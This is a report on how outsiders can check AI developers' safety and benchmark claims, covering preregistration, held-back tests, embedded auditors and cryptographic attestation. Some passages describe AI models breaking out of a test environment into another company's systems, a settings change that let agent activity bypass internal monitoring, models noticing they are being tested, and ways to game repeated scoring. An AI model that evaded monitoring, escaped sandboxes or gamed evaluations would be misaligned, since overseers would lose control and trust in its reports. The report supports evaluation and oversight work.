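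A numerical threshold makes a disagreement easier to pin down because both sides know what to measure. Anthropic judges that its models don't pose a serious risk from automated research, partly because it hasn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. Mowshowitz disputes this judgement, citing METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. That estimate is too close to the threshold to settle the matter.

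Developers can still change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons. Announcing such changes lets readers ask whether the developer moved a threshold because a model was getting close to it. When OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests, it added dated notes to the GPT-6 Astra card and published Astra's results on the new versions.

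OpenAI has also become clearer about what its hacking thresholds mean since it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the highest risk levels. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explained that its models could find flaws and pieces of attacks but hadn't carried out complete attacks without human help. This explanation directly addresses the definition of its Critical level, but the finding still depends on how hard the testers tried to make the models succeed.

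OpenAI moved Astra to a higher level because it couldn't rule out danger. Under this rule, a developer has to treat a model as dangerous when its tests are inconclusive, so it gains less from weak elicitation. Anthropic applies a similar rule to known biological weapons. The rule helps less if the developer wrongly believes its tests are conclusive.

Some system cards also include unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious hacking requests less often than any other model it was compared with, in tests run without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. But even a carefully reported result is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response.

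### When danger is also an advertisement

A warning can advertise a model's power, just as a Critical rating can, because a model that can break into well-protected computers can probably also find and fix flaws in them. The developer then has an incentive to elicit as much capability as possible and show the most impressive examples, as it does when making a capability claim.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to selected organisations, citing its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model to secure important software. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks.

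Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos, which gave outsiders a reason to believe its warning. But the restriction also kept most of them from testing the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" and wanted to know how much humans had helped the model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had presented Mythos as a serious threat in a video, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he later put the odds that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

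Anthropic did let some outsiders check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed all the public evidence Epoch could find, treating the ability to find software flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

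Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Some of the scores in the index came from the developers, but AISI's tests and other outside benchmarks also showed large gains.

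The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws in their software as their 2025 average (a 262% increase). But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. If spending rose 3.6-fold and the number of flaws found per dollar stayed the same, the increase would have happened without a better model. The security company AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

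Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite human researchers, although the model hadn't found any new types of flaw.

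Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still save a lot of work. If each report takes an hour to check, finding ten real flaws takes 100 hours when one report in ten is right, but only 20 hours when half are.

On 9 June, two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) warned that the new model's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. It also advertised Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards removed, as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, so its general release doesn't prove that the April warning was exaggerated. Its safety depends on how well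 its safeguards withstand attack, which Epoch's review of the model's abilities didn't test.

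## Reporting templates, preregistration and complete records of tests

To check a developer's score, an outsider needs to know how to repeat the test and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Several research groups have written templates that ask for this information. But a developer can fill in a template perfectly for one result and leave out ten others, so an outsider also needs to know which tests the developer planned and which it ran.

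### What published scores leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results into one database. As of June 2026, the results covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and came from 30 organisations, including developers and outside evaluators. The project's website shows each score with the available details of the test, and a warning when something important is missing.

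The most basic warning flags scores that don't report the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, or the maximum length of an answer. For agents, the check also covers the supporting software, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of scores. Of the database's 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, 202 lacked at least one setting. Even a score that passes may be hard to reproduce, because the check doesn't cover other details such as the hardware.

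Ghosh and colleagues also compared developers with outsiders in 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none. These cases are a small sample of nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark, and models that attract several testers may be unusual. The database also takes some results from leaderboards, so settings that developers did publish may be missing from it. An average of exactly zero makes this more plausible, because even careless developers should mention a setting occasionally.

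Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs, so readers had no other party's score to compare it with. Developers were the only source more often for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). But the safety benchmarks in this database test whether a model avoids harmful or abusive answers, and don't include the private tests of dangerous capabilities that developers describe in their system cards.

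### When two organisations report different scores

Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark in 181 cases. In 94 of these, or 51.9%, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, one organisation scored Meta's Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and another at 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

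Some of the other disagreements may also be mistakes in the database. Ghosh and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that their software had matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly. The software can create false disagreements by treating two different benchmarks as one, or make outside checks look rarer than they are by splitting one benchmark into two.

Chance also produces disagreements, which the 5% threshold doesn't allow for. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, two honest runs of a 100-question test will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. With 500 questions, this falls to about 11%.

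Ghosh and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement, 7.2% of all the pairs that more than one party had reported on. Most of those pairs probably have no measure that two organisations both used. Neither figure shows how often developers exaggerate. But a buyer who finds two different scores usually can't work out why they differ, because the settings are missing.

### Gaps in the papers that introduce benchmarks

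Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. The model had run with different supporting software in each test, and after an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight of them for agents. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it described the version of the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost of running it and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66.

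None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models, so readers can't tell whether a score came from one attempt at each task or a thousand. None identified the exact copy of the software environment either. Some gave only a label, which the software's maintainers can later attach to a newer version.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers did worse partly because only they were scored on the surrounding software. Their figures don't support this, since leaving out that item would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36. The audit is also a small pilot in which one person did all the scoring and, for two papers, had only the abstract and the project's code page.

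They found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions, so they recommend that testing software record the missing details automatically. This would cost almost nothing per run and wouldn't depend on anyone remembering to write them down.

### A template for tests of dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for reporting whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The template has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society.

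| Group | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Construction and grading | How many questions the test has and how the graders marked them |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards |
| Model's performance | How many runs the developer did and how uncertain the result is |
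| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how well they did |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have led to a different conclusion |

McCaslin and colleagues give example answers for each criterion. In one, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, because science students without expert training score 60%. A higher score would call for more tests. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques an attacker probably wouldn't need.

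Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the steps for growing a particular virus. A developer can still get full credit if it gives those details to an independent body and that body publicly confirms it has seen them.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported rather than how good the test is, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and score well. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because a full description would let readers see that the test was poor.

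In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM template to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute their findings before publication. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave example questions, full details of elicitation or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusions.

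A missing detail can change how readers interpret a test result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used a harder format that asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were already close to the highest score it allowed.

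For the second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Reed and colleagues added the missing human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, all from 2025, and Anthropic's recent system cards now state what score would be notable on each biology test. But developers still rarely state what evidence would change their overall conclusion. They may object that they weigh many kinds of evidence and can't reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could still publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a higher risk, and remain free to explain later why it decided otherwise.

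### Why a complete template can still mislead

A developer could run ten tests of whether its model can help make a weapon, report eight of them with every detail STREAM asks for, and leave out the two with worrying results.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about whether the model took tests that went unreported. They propose preregistration: before the results are known, the developer puts its planned tests, measures and thresholds in a public archive that records the date. Readers can then compare the plan with the final report and ask about anything missing.

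One of the main reasons developers benefit from withholding bad results is that buyers can't be sure there is a result to hide, and preregistration reduces that uncertainty. If a developer announces a test for March and has published nothing by June, buyers can be fairly sure it is hiding a result. The developer could still claim that the test failed for technical reasons, so the plan should also cover how failed runs will be handled.

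A plan also fixes the danger threshold in advance, so the developer can't wait for the score and then set the threshold just above it. Carro and colleagues stress that a developer may still depart from its plan or explore unexpected results, as long as it says so.

Few published AI results come with a preregistered plan. Ghosh and colleagues' database has a field for a link to one, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some evaluators do preregister tests. Carro and colleagues mention that AISI has said it does, partly because preregistration speeds up the work.

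### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has used preregistration for much longer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Researchers who register a trial in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov must name their main outcome in advance.

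None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, whereas all 25 later trials had. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 (8%) of the later ones.

Selective reporting could explain the fall. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't clearly identify a main outcome, so their researchers had room to emphasise whichever result looked best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If those 12 don't include the two successful trials, researchers free to choose their outcome could have reported success in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56%, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

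Kaplan and Irvin considered several other causes. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the change probably didn't come from comparing new drugs with effective treatments, which makes a benefit harder to show. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials, and other reporting rules had changed at about the same time.

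The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Many earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which respond to treatment more readily than death rates do. But Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials suggests that this change wasn't the main reason fewer trials found a benefit. Among trials whose main outcome was death or a serious event such as a stroke, roughly 7 of 13 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

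Unpublished failures are harder to rule out. If researchers before 2000 left failed trials unpublished, the earlier success rate would be too high. Kaplan and Irvin argue that nearly all of the institute's large trials get published, but the study they cite covered only papers from after 2000.

Every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so these data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. The 12 trials with other positive outcomes are the most useful evidence for AI, because they show how often researchers could have reported a success if they had been free to choose the measure afterwards.

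### Registering a test that takes an hour

A large heart trial takes years and involves many hospitals, so researchers could hardly run one in secret and register it afterwards. An AI developer can run a test overnight, see the score, and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. A developer that had already run the test would then have to rerun it with those changes, and might get a different result.

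*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard. It addresses researchers who use AI models to sort data and can keep rewording the instructions until they get the answer they want. A researcher would register the full procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist at registration, the researcher can't tune the procedure to it.

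To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues asked models to pick out AI-written texts among scientific reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. They tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models. In 73.9% of cases where a set produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next.

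In a second task, models compared what people had eaten on two days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time, and Thomas and colleagues counted it as a false result if a model chose the second day 53% of the time or more. The next model avoided the false result 72.7% of the time. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Of the seven sets that had produced false results on the previous model, six did not produce them on the first new model.

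Luck may account for part of the 72.7%. A model that guessed on 100 pairs of days would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and that lucky result would fail to recur 69% of the time. So the 72.7% doesn't prove that deliberate manipulation rarely carries over to new models. But the safeguard still works, because readers need protection from lucky results as well as manipulated ones.

An outside evaluator could easily preregister its tests and settings before a new model comes out. This is harder for developers, who have access to their own models long before the public does, so they would have to register their plans before they finished training. Even then, a developer could test many versions of a model and release the one with the highest score, as developers have done on Chatbot Arena, unless it also had to record every test.

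### Keeping a record of every run

A few researchers have built such records for their own experiments. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes software that starts an experiment only if the stored plan is unchanged. The researchers can add entries to a log of departures from the plan but can't delete any. After one part of the experiment failed repeatedly, they wrote in the log that they would count its result as missing if the fifth and final attempt also failed. That attempt failed, and they reported the result as missing.

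A developer can also prove later that a plan hasn't changed by publishing a digital fingerprint of it in advance. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it doesn't reveal the plan. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes researchers who computed a fingerprint of their criteria before each experiment and wrote down what they would claim for each possible outcome. Their first three tests missed the registered thresholds, and they reported all three failures.

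Their fingerprint method, MD5, lets someone prepare two different files with the same fingerprint. A developer with a reason to cheat could register one file and later produce the other, so an AI register would need a newer method.

A register can also limit the number of tries. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for tests of whether AI systems have made real discoveries. The tester starts with a fixed allowance for error, and every test that begins uses up part of it, even if the tester abandons the test because it is going badly. If the tester plans five tests and the total chance of a false success must stay below 5%, each test must meet a standard that chance alone would satisfy only 1% of the time.

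Recording every run may be impractical for developers that test their models constantly during training. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers say in advance which tests will track progress and which will assess the finished model. A public register could then list every run of the final tests but give only the number of runs of the progress tests. That number would matter more if the two sets shared questions, because the developer could have used the progress tests to tune the model.

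A published plan could help attackers or let other developers train for the tests, but Carro and colleagues allow private registration with a trusted outsider. They also admit that their method suits neither very short deadlines nor purely exploratory work. The problem with short deadlines is serious because AI safety teams often test models shortly before release.

The researchers who built these records were checking their own work and had little to gain from cheating. A developer could run a test outside the register and never mention a bad result. In medicine, major journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't registered in advance, so an unregistered success lost much of its value. Leaderboards, regulators and large customers could likewise refuse to accept unregistered AI results. But a developer could still practise in secret and then register only the tests it expected its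 model to do well on. To prevent that, someone else has to control the questions or watch the tests being run.

### Rewriting a claim so that outsiders can check it

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 54% on a test of laboratory skills and therefore poses no serious biological risk. A checkable version, with invented details, might read:

> Version 3.1 of the model, dated 2 May, answered 54% of 200 laboratory questions correctly, averaged over five runs (95% confidence interval 47% to 61%). The developer tested it without its training to refuse harmful requests, and gave it web search and up to 200,000 tokens per question. On 10 April, the developer registered that it would treat the ability as absent only if the whole interval was below 60%, the average score of science students. The result therefore does not rule out the ability. The developer had tried four prompts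 on 40 separate practice questions and kept the best one. Two earlier versions of the model scored 48% and 51% on the full test. The developer registered five biology tests, ran them all and reports four here. The fifth is too sensitive to publish, and a government institute has the results.

The short announcement and the longer version report the same score but lead to different conclusions. The announcement presents 54% as safely below the 60% threshold, although the margin of error with 200 questions is about seven points. If the score stayed at 54%, about 270 questions would have been enough to put the whole interval below the threshold. A reader of the longer version can work this out and ask the developer to add more questions.

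Anyone can look up the registration date and the threshold, and the institute can confirm that it has the fifth result. To repeat the test, an outsider would need both the questions and the version of the model without refusals. If the developer kept the only record of its runs, nobody else can confirm that it tried just four prompts.

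## Held-back tests, outside reviewers and cryptographic proof

Outsiders who don't want to rely on a developer's own records can use a test that someone else writes and keeps secret, or have reviewers inspect the work inside the company. The developer can also supply an attestation, which is technical proof that a specific test was run on a specific model and produced the stated result. These methods all make it harder for the developer to distort a result, but they require outsiders to trust someone or something else instead.

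### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

In a held-back test, the evaluator keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. A developer sees only its score. But each score reveals a little about the answers, and a developer that gets many scores can combine them to learn more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains how this happens in contests on the website Kaggle, where competitors can see the questions but not the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows nothing submits 200 sets of random answers. About half will score above 50% by luck, averaging about 51.3%. For each question, the competitor then picks the answer that most of these lucky sets gave. The combined answers will score about 60%, although the competitor would still get only about half of any new questions right. Publishing the best of the 200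 sets instead would give a score of about 54%.

An AI developer wouldn't submit random answers, but it exploits the same leak, perhaps without meaning to, if it keeps the changes that raise its model's score and drops those that lower it.

### How the Ladder protects a test by revealing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each new score with the best one already published for that competitor. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points and a published best of 70%, new scores of 55% and 71.3% would both appear as 70%, and 72.6% would appear as 72%.

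Random answers soon stop setting records, so most of the attacker's later submissions reveal almost nothing. If a competitor makes k submissions to a test with n questions and sees exact scores, the attack can create an error that grows in proportion to

√(k/n).

Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error very probably stays within a constant multiple of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

whatever the competitor does. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by a quarter at most.

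They also simulated the attack on a test with 4,000 hidden answers. Kaggle's nearly exact scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, only a few places in the top ten changed. The differences weren't statistically significant, so most of the detail the Ladder removed was noise.

Readers can end up better informed when the evaluator publishes less, because publishing exact scores makes later scores less accurate. For any single submission, the Ladder's score is a garbling of the exact score, so Blackwell's theorem implies that no user should prefer it. But the theorem takes the test's accuracy as given, so it doesn't cover the effect of publishing on later scores.

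The Ladder works less well on small tests, where an attack described in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) badly inflates its scores. The paper proposes that the evaluator instead publish a bootstrapped estimate, calculated by rescoring the answers on questions drawn at random from the test, some more than once. Small tests are common in AI. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 tasks. The Ladder also gives a developer no credit for a real improvement smaller than the step.

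### Who checks a secret test

If a test is secret, outsiders have to trust the evaluator. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, but outsiders can't check a secret test this way. An evaluator could also give the questions to a favoured customer, and a developer that pays for a test may own the questions, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath. To get answers, even an honest evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could save them.

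One solution is to show different people different amounts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with a test of how well AI models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe what each group can see:

- The public sees the scoring rules, the automated grader's error rates and an overall grade for each of the eight models. Results for each type of harm, such as weapons or hate, are averages over all eight.
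- Authorised auditors and researchers can also see the attack prompts, the models' responses and the scoring records. A member organisation has already reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts from the public because attackers could use them and developers could train their models against them. It also withholds each model's results by type of harm, because it can't yet say how accurate they are. The grader makes more errors than MLCommons wants, and the test has only 24 original prompts for each type of harm. If a model failed on half of 24 independent prompts, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

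MLCommons plans to publish more detailed results once it can attach margins of error. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would be valuable. But for weapons of mass harm, MLCommons expects only ever to publish averages across all models, so a buyer comparing two models with the same overall grade would not know which was more likely to help with such a weapon.

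### When secret tests measure the wrong thing

A secret version of a test can also reward different skills from the public version. Dave and colleagues explored this in their simulated evaluation market, where language models made decisions for six developers over 40 monthly rounds. The market had 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched.

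When held-back benchmarks replaced public ones, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13. It widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning in all ten runs.

The simulation assumes that the secret questions weight skills slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. If a public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 65%, the model scores 67. If the secret version weights the two skills equally, it scores 70. Doctors still need the original mix of skills, so the model is no more useful to them despite the higher score. In the simulation, most benchmarks rewarded reasoning more than knowledge, so developers had concentrated on reasoning. On most of the other benchmarks, the secret version instead shifted weight from developers' stronger skills to their weaker ones, which brought scores closer to what customers experienced.

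Secrecy alone had no consistent effect. When the secret tests weighted skills exactly as the public ones did, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about as often as it would by chance. The results therefore depend on how the researchers chose to shift the weights. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast. An evaluator could test the idea on a real benchmark by checking whether the secret and public questions require the same skills.

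### Reviewers with access to the company

A held-back test covers only the model the evaluator receives and the questions in the test. Outside reviewers can also examine a developer's records, question its staff and look at models it uses internally but never sells.

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as checking leading developers' safety and security claims with deep access to private information. Auditors would look at the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and makes safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The researchers recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.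 At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the researchers think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a more specific design, in which evaluators work inside a developer's offices with the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would first examine how the company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models behave as intended. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why.

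Two early visits suggest what this kind of access can add. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing one software setting, for example, relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Testing a finished model from outside would not have revealed this weakness.

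The second visit was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

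Reviewers with access during training could also find problems that the finished model no longer shows. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They warn that some misbehaviour can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model learns to describe its reasoning innocently.

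*Best Practice*, guidance from government evaluators, addresses the narrower problem of how third parties should run existing automated tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Under the guidance, evaluators should decide what they want to measure before testing and record each change to the setup and its effect. They should score every model by the same rules, but may use different prompts when trying to get the best performance from each. They should also check an automated grader against human judgements.

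Following the guidance would reduce noise and weak elicitation, but it wouldn't stop a developer from hiding the results. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results and has no section on publication or redaction. An evaluator could follow all of it and still have a contract that lets the developer block the report.

### Who decides what gets published

If a developer can block a review, it can withhold the review like any other result. Outsiders can treat a missing report as bad news only if they know one was due, so developers would need to say when they are hosting reviewers and when the report will appear.

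Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, such as details that would help an attacker. The evaluator would control the rest of the report and say whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. Readers would know when a conclusion rested on evidence they couldn't see, and the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing.

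Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish only a summary or a redacted version of the report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, received the full text. The company could correct factual errors but not improperly influence the conclusions. Boards and regulators might then learn a great deal, but buyers would have to trust them to act on it.

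Both proposals depend on access that a developer could withdraw. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting embedded reviewers, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement. But even an evaluator the company doesn't pay has a reason to soften its report if it wants to be invited back. Charnock and colleagues want companies to agree in advance to terms that protect reviewers' access and independence. They also recommend that reviewers take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if that fails, eventually to a government body.

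### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Reviewers also need employees who can speak to them frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

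The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's decision was justified without knowing what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed.

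Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff often know things about safety systems that nobody has written down, so reviewers would lose information they couldn't get from documents. But a company has good reasons not to let each employee decide alone which secrets to share. A written agreement could specify in advance what employees may tell reviewers and through which channels. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, let employees share confidential information during the investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents.

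### Running a test in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware can reduce the need to trust either the developer or the evaluator. Some computer chips can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests there:

1. The protected area starts a program that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the program with a secret key, so that both the developer and the auditor can check that the right program is running.
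2. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its test, so that only this program can open them.
3. The program runs the test and releases one overall score. The chip signs a statement that links the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking software, and the program publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When customers later use the model in protected hardware, the program first checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

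The auditor doesn't see the model's parameters, the developer doesn't see the questions, and the public sees the score and the fingerprints. A developer therefore can't invent a score or save the questions. It also can't test one version and sell another under the same attestation, which would have kept customers from mistaking the version of Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard for the one released.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU). Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and the protection itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers also had to compress the model to make it fit, and the compressed model answered 51% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the full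 model. The signed score was accurate for the compressed model but understated what the full model could do, which would be a serious problem in a test of dangerous abilities.

Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on up to eight GPUs with and without the protection. A well-configured system was about 1% to 3% slower with it, while a badly configured one lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they didn't measure the overhead of attestation itself. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports small slowdowns, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

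Anyone who relies on the signature must trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has broken into the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that chip makers have traded some resistance to physical attacks for speed. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such hardware and run GPU work outside the protected area while still passing NVIDIA's attestation checks.

A developer that runs the test in its own data centre has physical access to the machine, so the test would be safer in a building someone else controls. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers and letting readers choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but the model and the questions would leak if any one of the machines were compromised.

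### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets someone show they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. It doesn't require trusting a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could use such proofs for a benchmark.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model's parameters, which commits it to that model. It then runs the test and, for each answer, creates a proof that the committed model produced it from that question. Finally, it combines the proofs with the correct answers to show the overall score. If a customer later doubts that an answer came from the same model, they can challenge the developer to prove it. Anyone can check the proofs without learning the parameters. The developer sees the questions, so this version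 doesn't protect a held-back test.

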